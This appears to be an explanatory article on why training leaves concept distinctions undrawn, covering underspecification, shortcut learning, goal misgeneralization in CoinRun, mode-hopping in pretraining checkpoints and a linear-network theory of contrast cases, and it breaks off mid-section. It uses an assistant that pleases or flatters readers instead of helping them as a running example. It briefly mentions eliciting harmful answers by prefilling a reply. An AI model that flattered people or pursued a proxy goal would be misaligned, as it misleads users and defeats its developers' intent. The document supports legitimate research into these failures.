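# Concept boundaries a model never had to draw during training

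## What does it mean for training to leave a distinction undrawn?

An undrawn distinction is a difference between two concepts that a machine-learning model never had to learn, because the two occurred together in all or nearly all of its training examples. In a standard example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model that learns to label photographs can do well by detecting either, and its success on ordinary photographs does not show which it detects. Researchers in computer vision, statistics and AI safety have studied versions of this problem under several names, including underspecification, shortcut learning, spurious correlation and goal misgeneralization. The stakes are higher in AI safety, where an assistant that learns from human approval may or may not learn to separate helping people from pleasing them, or true statements from ones that merely sound right.

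### How training shapes a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose adjustable numbers, called weights, set the strength of the connections between their parts. A training algorithm runs the network on an example, scores the output, and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the score. Sometimes the score is a loss, which measures how far the output was from a known right answer. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Either way, the examples affect the weights only through the score. If two rules for producing outputs would get the same score on every training example, the scores provide no basis for choosing between them.

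Developers build a language model in stages, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pretraining runs the network through billions or trillions of examples and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. For text, the task is usually to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. Developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its scores to train the assistant. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most techniques for alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people want) work by reshaping the data that a model effectively trains on. If they are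 right, an alignment technique may leave open whatever the data leave open.

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called its activations. An internal representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces. People writing about datasets use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as the colour of a bird's wing, while researchers who study the insides of networks use it to mean some unit of the model itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of activations and components of circuits among the units researchers have called features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "concept" as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, whether or not people have a word for it.

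### Helping and pleasing

Suppose developers train an assistant on ratings. Each answer may or may not help the reader, and may or may not please the reader, which gives four kinds of answer.

| | Pleases | Does not please |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | Both: a friendly, correct repair of the reader's code | Contrast case: an accurate warning that the reader's business plan will fail |
| **Does not help** | Contrast case: warm praise for the plan that will fail | Neither: a rude and mistaken reply |

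Now suppose every training answer either both helps and pleases or does neither, with high ratings for the first kind and low ratings for the second. The rules "give answers that help" and "give answers that please" both fit these ratings, as do a rule that favours only answers with both properties and a rule that favours answers with either. Two of the four combinations of properties have no examples, and a rule could rate each of them high or low, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit. More data from the other two combinations cannot separate these rules. If a third property, such as sounding confident, is present exactly when the first two are, then six of the eight combinations have no examples and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit.

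Contrast cases would fill the empty cells. A contrast case is a training example that contains only one of two concepts that usually occur together, and whose training signal depends on which one it contains. The signal matters as much as the content, because praise for a doomed plan does nothing to separate the four rules if it has no rating or the same rating as everything else.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise a version of this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their example is a simulated mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" is the true goal and "go to the corner" is a proxy for it. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every course of action that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so the maze can never produce a training signal against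 heading for the corner. They call all other mazes distinguishing, and prove that including a few of them in training may not be enough. If their share is no larger than the optimiser's margin of error, some policy counts as near-optimal in training but still heads for the corner in every maze. In the table's example, with ratings between 0 and 1, if one rated answer in a thousand is a contrast case, an assistant that always aims to please loses at most a thousandth of a point on average. The theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but not which policy training would return.

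### Underspecification, spurious correlation, shortcut

These three terms describe a training procedure, a dataset and a finished model, though people often use them interchangeably.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind that the developers kept back for testing. The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Testing on held-out data doesn't expose the problem, because that data leaves the same distinctions undrawn. If helping and pleasing coincide in all the ratings, they also coincide in the ratings set aside for the test, so all four rules pass.

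*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if it is to classify them by habitat. Likewise, pleasing is the spurious feature in the table if developers want a helpful assistant, but helping would be the spurious feature if they wanted a machine that pays compliments.

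This usage differs from the one in statistics, where a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang (2024) found in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that very few papers in the field rely on the causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, differs from what a human would use, or does social harm. This difference in usage is especially awkward for ratings, because people tend to score answers higher when they enjoy reading them, so a pleasant answer may well cause a high rating. That correlation would be genuine in the statistical sense and spurious only relative to what the designers meant the ratings to measure.

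*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule, learned by a model, that works well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. A convolutional network, whose design treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken that shortcut. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one rule when several fit the data.

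An assistant could therefore be trained with an underspecified procedure, on data with a spurious correlation, and still not learn a shortcut. It would have learned "help" when it could instead have learned "please".

### A tie and a misdirected signal

So far the ratings have not covered the contrast cells, so "help" and "please" earn the same score and something other than the data must break the tie. A misdirected signal is a different fault, in which the training set does contain contrast cases but the signal rewards the wrong side of them. If 90 of 100 rated answers fall under "both" or "neither", the other 10 are contrast cases, and the raters side with pleasing in 7 of those 10, then the rule "help" agrees with 93 ratings and the rule "please" with 97. A learner that fits the data as well as it can will choose "please", and more ratings from the same raters will only strengthen that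 choice. Collecting correctly rated contrast cases resolves a tie, but fixing a misdirected signal requires changing how the rating works.

D'Amour and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between underspecified failures and what they call structural ones. Their structural example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, and the ink carried information that the image might otherwise lack, so the best possible predictor on that dataset had to use it. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, they suggest comparing models trained identically. The models should share a structural defect, whereas underspecified training yields models that match on held-out data but diverge under new conditions, even when only their random starting points differed. Divergence is good evidence of a tie, but agreement does not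 rule one out, because an inductive bias that all the models share could break the tie the same way every time.

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding terms are specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Specification gaming occurs when the designers' specification is flawed, while *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates goal misgeneralization with a video-game agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. The reward was correct, but reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level in training, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The two faults can overlap in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in mazes that distinguish between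 the goals, but concede that real reward functions may go wrong in such corner cases. An observer also cannot identify the fault from behaviour alone, since an assistant that praises a doomed business plan could have come from either kind of training.

Nelson Goodman described an older version of this tie in 1955, which he called the new riddle of induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but they predict different colours for the first emerald examined after *t*. Choosing the simpler hypothesis does not help, because in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its mirror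 image "bleen", "green" needs the complicated definition with a date in it. Goodman's answer was that people favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more of their past predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that machine-learning researchers now face a similar question. Inductive bias does for a network roughly what entrenchment does for Goodman's speakers. Engineers can also get the deciding evidence now, by writing an answer that is useful but unwelcome, whereas nobody can examine a post-*t* emerald before *t*.

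### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who complains that a model cannot tell helping users from pleasing them may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the training data had no cases that tested the difference, that the model does not represent the difference, or that the model represents it but does not act on it.

Researchers can determine whether the data test a distinction by examining the examples and their scores, without looking inside the model. The direct method is to count the contrast cases and check whether the score depends on which concept is present. This is feasible for a set of ratings but much harder for trillions of words of pretraining text. Indirect evidence comes from testing models on specially designed inputs, which D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests. If several models score equally well on held-out data but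 disagree about contrast cases, the training did not determine how to draw the distinction.

Showing that a model does not represent a distinction requires finding the two concepts merged in its activations. Researchers usually look for them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations. They often report its success as AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe also needs contrast cases, in which one property appears without the other. If every answer it learns from is either both helpful and pleasant or neither, a supposed probe for helpfulness could reach a perfect score by detecting pleasantness. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the distinction is missing, since the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier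 cannot read. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina, whose output contains the identity of the object in view but needs much more processing before a linear decoder could extract it. Behavioural tests are even weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, they can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

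Missing contrast cases do not by themselves show that a language model has merged two concepts such as helpfulness and flattery, because the model has usually met both in many other settings before anyone rates its answers. For some learners the inference would be sound. Goodman raised a difficulty of this sort for Rudolf Carnap, who had proposed to reconstruct qualities such as colours purely from which experiences resemble one another. If green only ever occurs alongside black, Carnap's method yields no class of green things, a difficulty Goodman called "constant companionship".

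A model may also represent a distinction but respond the same way regardless, so that the concepts are merged only in its behaviour. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) studies one such case, in which a model's activations encode the right option but it gives a different answer. To establish such a gap, researchers need a probe that succeeds on contrast cases and outputs that don't vary with what the probe detects. They also need an intervention, because a property can be readable from the activations without the output depending on it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites an example of such dependence, in which one direction in the activations accounts for most of a model's refusals and erasing it from every layer stops them. The same experiment on helpfulness would erase whatever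 the probe reads and compare the answers before and after. If they stay the same, the model probably represented the distinction without using it, unless a second copy of the information survives elsewhere in the network.

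## When several rules fit the training data, which one does a model learn?

We can't tell which rule a model will learn by counting the contrast cases in its training data, though the count can show that the data doesn't draw a distinction. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues studied this question by training the same models many times and comparing the results.

### Training the same model many times

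They reran each of several standard training pipelines with the same examples, architecture and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as a network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They checked that the resulting models scored about equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests on all of them to see whether their scores differed more.

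For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The copies classified about 76% of held-out photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy dropped to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy varied much less between copies when the brightness was changed. The training photographs had largely determined how a network would handle a brighter picture, but not a pixelated one.

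The medical models behaved similarly. Networks that graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease agreed closely on images from familiar cameras but diverged on images from a type of camera absent from the training set. Skin-condition classifiers with matching overall accuracy differed in their accuracy on particular skin types. Two models with the same test score could therefore perform differently on the same patients, and a hospital could not use that score to choose between them.

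For language, the team used BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They pretrained it from five random starting points and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. The models scored alike on the ordinary tests but relied to different degrees on stereotypes about which occupations go with which gender. Their scores also differed on HANS, a stress test designed to catch models that judge whether one sentence follows from another by checking for shared words. "The lawyer thanked the judge" shares every word with "the judge thanked the lawyer", but neither follows from the other. A model that only checked for shared words would still get most of the sentence pairs in the training data right.

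This finding has held up, and later work has added detail about how the results are distributed. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two arithmetic tasks, one of which was counting from one number to another. At each model size, they trained 250 networks on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of 60. At many sizes, the scores clustered near success or near failure, with few in between. Plausibly, a rule for counting to any length and a rule that works only at familiar lengths score equally well in training, and each run learns one or the other.

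Larger networks did not always succeed more often. On the second task, a form of addition, the share of successful runs generally rose with size. On counting, widening the networks lowered that share over a middle range of sizes before it rose again, even though the successful runs kept getting better. Zhao and colleagues also found clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models, on a multiple-choice benchmark. However, they used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they randomised only the last attention layer and the output layer before continuing the training. Developers rarely repeat the full training of a large model because it costs too much, so nobody knows how much a leading assistant would vary from one full training run to another.

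### From overfitting to the intended rule

The seed experiments show that several rules can pass the same test. Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules by how far from the training examples each one keeps working. Their levels are nested, so every rule that passes a harder test also passes the easier ones. The table applies these levels to the pictures of stars and moons, in which each kind of object always appeared in the same two corners.

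| Kind of rule | Example | First test it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel | The training pictures |
| Overfitting solution | Memorise the training pictures one by one | Held-out pictures of the same kind |
| Shortcut | Go by the object's location | Pictures with the objects moved |
| Intended solution | Go by the object's shape | None of these |

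Testing on held-out data is a good defence against overfitting, but it is harder to tell a shortcut from the intended solution. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the network cannot learn the difference from the training data, because it depends on what people had in mind. The copies of ResNet-50 all passed the held-out test, so they differed in which rules from the last two rows they had learned.

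Larger datasets help less than one might expect. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts. In one of their examples, a network learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Training on more scans from the same hospitals would have strengthened this rule.

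They also blame the task. A classifier only needs some feature that separates the categories in its dataset, not a full account of what a cat is. Standard image classifiers rely heavily on surface texture, so they label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin "elephant". Texture is a real property of cats, but the network wrongly treats it as the definition. An assistant could similarly learn to treat friendliness as the definition of helpfulness, when it is often part of a helpful answer but never all of it.

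### Why the easier feature usually wins

Geirhos and colleagues' levels describe what a network has learned but do not predict it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) looked for a predictor in untrained networks. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and used linear probes to test how well each property could be read from the networks' activations. Even with random weights, the activations carried a good deal of information about these properties. Colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

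They then built training sets in which two properties predicted the label equally well. For example, if every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, a network could identify the category from either shape or colour. After training, colour was much easier to read from the network than shape. When the two properties were shape and texture, shape was easier to read. In both architectures they tried, the property that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read before it. In some layers, the other property became harder to read than it had been before training, so a model may partly lose distinctions it doesn't use.

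This order does not hold in general. ImageNet classifiers tend to favour texture over shape, the reverse of what Hermann and Lampinen found on their synthetic images. Networks do seem to rely on whatever features their starting state and data make easy to extract, but anyone applying this principle has to measure how easy features are to extract for each network and dataset.

Another of their experiments used two features that were not equally accurate. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first half contained an easy feature, which a single layer of a network could extract, and the second half a hard one, which required combining digits in a non-additive way (an "exclusive or"). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on the easy one. If the two features err independently, 26 of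 every 100 training examples were contrast cases, where the features disagreed, and the hard feature was right on 18 of those. The result shows that ease can outweigh accuracy, but the network was small and had only 256 training examples, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in large models.

Researchers call the general tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured it on datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones, each enough on its own to predict the label. Scrambling the simple feature in the test data lowered the networks' AUROC to 0.5, which is chance. Scrambling all the complex features instead left it at 1.0, so the networks were not using them. Increasing the number of complex features made no difference.

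Another test from the same work joined two images side by side. In one class, a handwritten 0 appeared with a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 appeared with a truck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that none of the networks used the vehicles to tell the classes apart. Larger models, ensembles of several models and training on deliberately perturbed images did not change this. But the paper also reports a way to find networks that do use the vehicles, by treating the top-ranked components in a mathematical decomposition of a network as its most important features. The strong preference for the digit may therefore come from the usual training methods more than from neural networks as such.

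Why should a network behave this way? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending someone the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects whatever the rule gets wrong:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the labels, given the rule

A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but the sender transmits that description only once, whereas better predictions save bits on every example. The theory therefore predicts that a learner will start with a simple shortcut and move to a more complex feature once it has enough data for the bits saved to exceed the extra bits of description. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks followed this sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark.

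The formula makes the network's choice on Hermann and Lampinen's strings look less strange. Encoding each label takes about 0.72 bits with a rule that is right 80% of the time and about 0.47 bits with one that is right 90% of the time. Over 256 examples the more accurate rule saves roughly 65 bits, so it shortens the total description only if the rule itself takes less than 65 extra bits to describe. When both rules predict the labels equally well, the saving is zero however large the dataset is. On this account, a billion digits paired with vehicles give a network no more reason to use the vehicles than a thousand do.

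Researchers disagree about where the bias towards simple rules comes from. Some attribute it to the training process, which picks up simple patterns first, and others to the network's architecture. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes how, even before training, randomly chosen weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work that traces this preference to the functions applied inside each layer, and experiments in which deeper networks had a stronger bias towards shortcuts. Both explanations can be true, and under either we would expect a model to favour simpler rules.

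Much of the literature credits simplicity bias for neural networks' ability to generalise at all, so removing it altogether would probably be a mistake. A network with millions of weights could memorise its training set, and a preference for simple functions makes that less likely. In terms of Geirhos and colleagues' levels, simplicity bias protects against overfitting but may then favour a shortcut over the intended solution.

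Transformers also show this bias towards easy features, as older image classifiers do. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites experiments in which the bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which transformers failed to learn. The general claim that networks favour easy features looks secure, but it is harder to predict which features will be easy for a large language model. For an untrained network, praise in an answer is probably easier to detect than a flaw in the reader's business plan. But an assistant's post-training starts from a pretrained network, which may already detect both easily.

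### The coin at the end of the level

The same problem arises for systems that act. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of it in such systems. The best known is the coin-collecting agent described earlier, which played a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The game generated new levels throughout training, so the agent had to learn general skills, but the coin always lay against a wall at the right-hand end.

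The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent whose capabilities fail to generalise might fall into a pit or stand still. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but its behaviour serves a different goal, which could make the failure more dangerous in a more capable system.

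Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent picked up the relocated coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. The coin often lies on the agent's way, and a program that only moved and jumped to the right, at random, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly comes from surviving longer, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent hit it somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have attracted it slightly. Shah and colleagues also replicated the main result, so the basic finding is solid even if its exact size depends on the scoring.

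"Reach the end" is also ambiguous. The algorithm trains two parts together on the same reward, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, but the critic's estimates peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", while the intended goal was the coin.

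A maze experiment from the same work removed location as a clue. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing by colour rather than shape. Hermann and Lampinen's image classifiers also favoured colour over shape, although the two kinds of training are quite different and the match could be a coincidence.

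Sometimes a model learns a proxy because the proxy guides it more often than the real goal does. In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect more keys than there were chests to open.

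These results were consistent across random seeds, unlike those for the pixelated photographs. This may be because the seed matters mainly when no rule is much easier to learn than the others, and running right is probably far easier to learn than recognising a coin.

In this game, misgeneralization fell sharply when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was also enough, though how much contrast a model needs in general is a separate question. Armstrong and colleagues instead used an algorithm owned by their company, Aligned AI. It used unrewarded test levels to construct two candidate goals, which the reward in 100,000 training levels had not distinguished, and showed a person an image typical of each. After the person made a single choice, picking the right goal, the agent trained further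 on it and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

### Mode-hopping in language models

All of these experiments examined models at the end of training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed language models during pretraining and found that the rule a model follows can keep changing. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models with many released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), at sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

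The tests were short prompts whose worked examples fit more than one rule. One prompt contains simple sums whose correct answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The examples fit both "do the arithmetic" and "add one to the previous answer", so the last sum shows which rule a checkpoint favours when the prompt is ambiguous. In CoinRun, the case that would have separated the rules was missing from the training data rather than from the examples in a prompt.

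The larger OLMo3 model answered 81% of these questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of pretraining. At 2.19 trillion it answered none correctly, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Wen and colleagues call such sudden reversals mode-hopping, and they found them in several other tests. In one, the examples labelled positive film reviews "negative" and vice versa, and the model could either follow the examples or use the labels' usual meanings. Another presented obviously true and obviously false statements and then asked about surprising facts, to separate truth from what merely sounds true.

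Meanwhile the pretraining loss and the scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. D'Amour and colleagues had found that separately trained models could differ despite equal scores, and these experiments found the same for neighbouring checkpoints of a single model.

Several checks suggest that this pattern isn't just noise. Wen and colleagues obtained the same pattern when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. A single further training step barely changed the results, which suggests that each checkpoint has a definite tendency rather than being balanced between two. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without eliminating them. Results on reworded versions of the same film-review test also rose and fell together, which random error would not produce.

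Their preferred explanation is that shallow and general mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity. The model learns shallow patterns early in pretraining and develops more general mechanisms later, and the data in each stretch of training may tip the balance between them. To test this, they continued training one checkpoint on data that had previously strengthened either pattern-matching or arithmetic. Each selection kept the model's behaviour steady in the expected direction, while with randomly chosen data the model kept switching between the two. This is encouraging evidence that the data plays a role, but the experiment was small, used only one type of prompt, and didn't identify the competing mechanisms.

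A checkpoint can favour the general rule for one distinction and the shallow rule for another, so passing one test is weak evidence that it will pass the next. Across checkpoints, the correlation between scores on two standard collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between classifying sentiment and classifying topics was close to zero. The correlations were higher in larger models. Larger models also chose the general rule more often, but not when Wen and colleagues compared models that had used the same amount of computation.

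Mode-hopping also makes it harder to use simplicity to explain which rule a model learns. In May 2026, Wen and colleagues presented the first version of their paper as a refutation of the belief that "simpler solutions generalize better". The September version is rightly more cautious. They compared several measures of a model's internal complexity with how well it generalised, choosing the best-performing layer each time. The average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but even a random measure reached 0.4 when the best layer was chosen. Some checkpoints that generalised well had complex internal activity and others had simple activity. These results don't contradict the finding that networks tend to learn easy features first, but they do suggest that a general measure of simplicity will not show which rule a large language model currently follows.

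Other studies find much more regularity in pretraining. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) explains much of what models do at each stage with simple quantities, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the words before it. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* compared five pretraining runs and found that the models' predictions of individual words often improved or worsened suddenly, but at surprisingly similar points in each run. Both studies concern ordinary text, where the shallow rule and the general rule mostly agree, so their results are compatible with instability on prompts designed to separate the two. The OLMo3 and Apertus checkpoints each come from a single run, so they can't show whether a second run would hop between the rules at the same points.

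The instability matters for alignment because post-training has to start from some checkpoint. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. This left some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. They also picked two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that had done well on their prompts and one that had done badly, and gave both the same general post-training with some safety examples. They then tried to elicit harmful answers by writing the opening words of the model's reply. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53% for robustness to this attack, and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint, which developers would normally use.

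## How much contrast does a model need before it separates two concepts?

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent most of the misgeneralization. That percentage doesn't apply to other models and tasks. But for one very simple kind of network, we can calculate how the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how often it matters in the training data.

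### A network simple enough to solve

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one table of weights and then multiply the result by a second. A single table could compute anything the two compute together, but having two changes how the network learns. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of these predictions.

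Saxe and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split the correlations between items and properties into independent parts called modes. Each mode links a grouping of the items to the properties that go with it, and its strength, s, measures how much of the pattern in the data it accounts for. In a small dataset about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode covers what all four have in common and another separates the animals from the plants. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

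The network starts with small random weights, so it has only a faint trace of each mode. If a is the strength of a mode in the network at time t, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that gets shorter as the learning rate rises. The mode grows until a reaches s. Growth is slow while a is tiny, because training changes each table in proportion to the weights in the other. To get from a small starting strength ε to within ε of its full strength, a mode needs a time of about

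t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

so a mode half as strong takes almost twice as long. In a network with only one table the time is τ ln(s/ε), and weak modes take no longer than strong ones.

Now imagine a network that sees two equally common kinds of answer, honest praise and flattery. Readers enjoy both every time. In a fraction p of episodes a careful rater also checks the answer, giving honest praise +1 and flattery −1, and in all other episodes this second score is 0. If we scale the inputs to have unit correlation, the correlations between the two kinds of answer and the two scores are:

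enjoyment: (1, 1)/√2

careful rating: (p, −p)/√2

These rows are at right angles, so each one is a mode, and its length is the mode's strength. The shared mode has strength 1 and the distinguishing mode has strength p. With ε = 0.0001, the learning times are as follows.

| Mode | Strength | Time with two tables | Time with one table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 9τ | 9τ |
| Distinguishing, p = 0.1 | 0.1 | 69τ | 7τ |
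| Distinguishing, p = 0.01 | 0.01 | 461τ | 5τ |
| Distinguishing, p = 0 | 0 | never | never |

By 9τ, the two-table network has finished learning that readers enjoy both kinds of answer, but a distinguishing mode with p = 0.01 has grown only from 0.0001 to 0.00012. It doesn't reach half its final strength until about 230τ. If training stops at 100τ, the distinguishing mode reaches 98% of its full strength when the rater checks 5% of answers, but only 7% when the rater checks 1%. A smooth formula can therefore produce an apparent threshold, whose position depends on how long training lasts.

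Multiplying each learning time by p gives the amount of contrast the network has received by the end, which is 6.9τ worth of checked answers when p is 0.1 and 4.6τ when p is 0.01. The network therefore needs slightly fewer contrast cases when they are rare, but it has to train for much longer to encounter them.

When contrast is rare, the distinction also stays faint, however long training lasts. The best prediction of the careful rating is its average, so for p = 0.01 the network ends up predicting +0.01 for honest praise and −0.01 for flattery. Between the two tables, the distinction has a size of √p, or 0.1 in each direction, so the two kinds of answer are further apart inside the network than in its output.

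Before the network learns a fine distinction, it treats the items on either side as alike. In the dataset of animals and plants, it learns to separate animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. Between these two stages, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises, and it falls only once the network has learned the weaker mode, which separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to that of children who believe that worms have bones.

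Noise can hide a distinction completely, even when the data support it. Saxe and colleagues consider a category whose members tend to share certain features, buried among unrelated items and features. They define the category's coherence as

C = SNR × (items in the category × features in the category) / √(all items × all features)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often those features occur inside the category than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 items and 30 features comes to 0.71 and is lost in the noise.

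These results assume slow learning, uncorrelated inputs and a network that starts with almost no knowledge. Saxe and colleagues warn that learning can look very different when a network already has substantial knowledge, so the formula can't be applied directly to a pretrained language model. Such a model may already distinguish honest praise from flattery, and a few contrast cases might then be enough, because the ratings only have to attach a score to that distinction. It may also have a strong tendency to ignore the difference. The formula explains why rare contrast can be slow to take effect, but it can't be used to calculate what percentage of an assistant's training examples should be contrast cases.

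### The horse and the grass

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 to match pictures with captions, shows what can happen on a large scale when contrast cases are missing. One network, called an encoder, turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. The similarity between the two lists is the score. In training, CLIP receives about 32,000 pictures at a time along with their captions, and learns to match each picture to its own caption. Researchers call the wrong captions negatives.

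In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether vision-language models can tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". They built almost 24,000 test cases of this kind, each with a photograph and two captions. CLIP averaged 59% accuracy, while guessing would get 50%. On a second test, which swapped descriptions, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door", it scored 62%. Some other models did much better on this second test, including BLIP, which scored 88%. But BLIP was close to chance on verbs, and another model, Flava, scored only 25% on the first test, well below chance.

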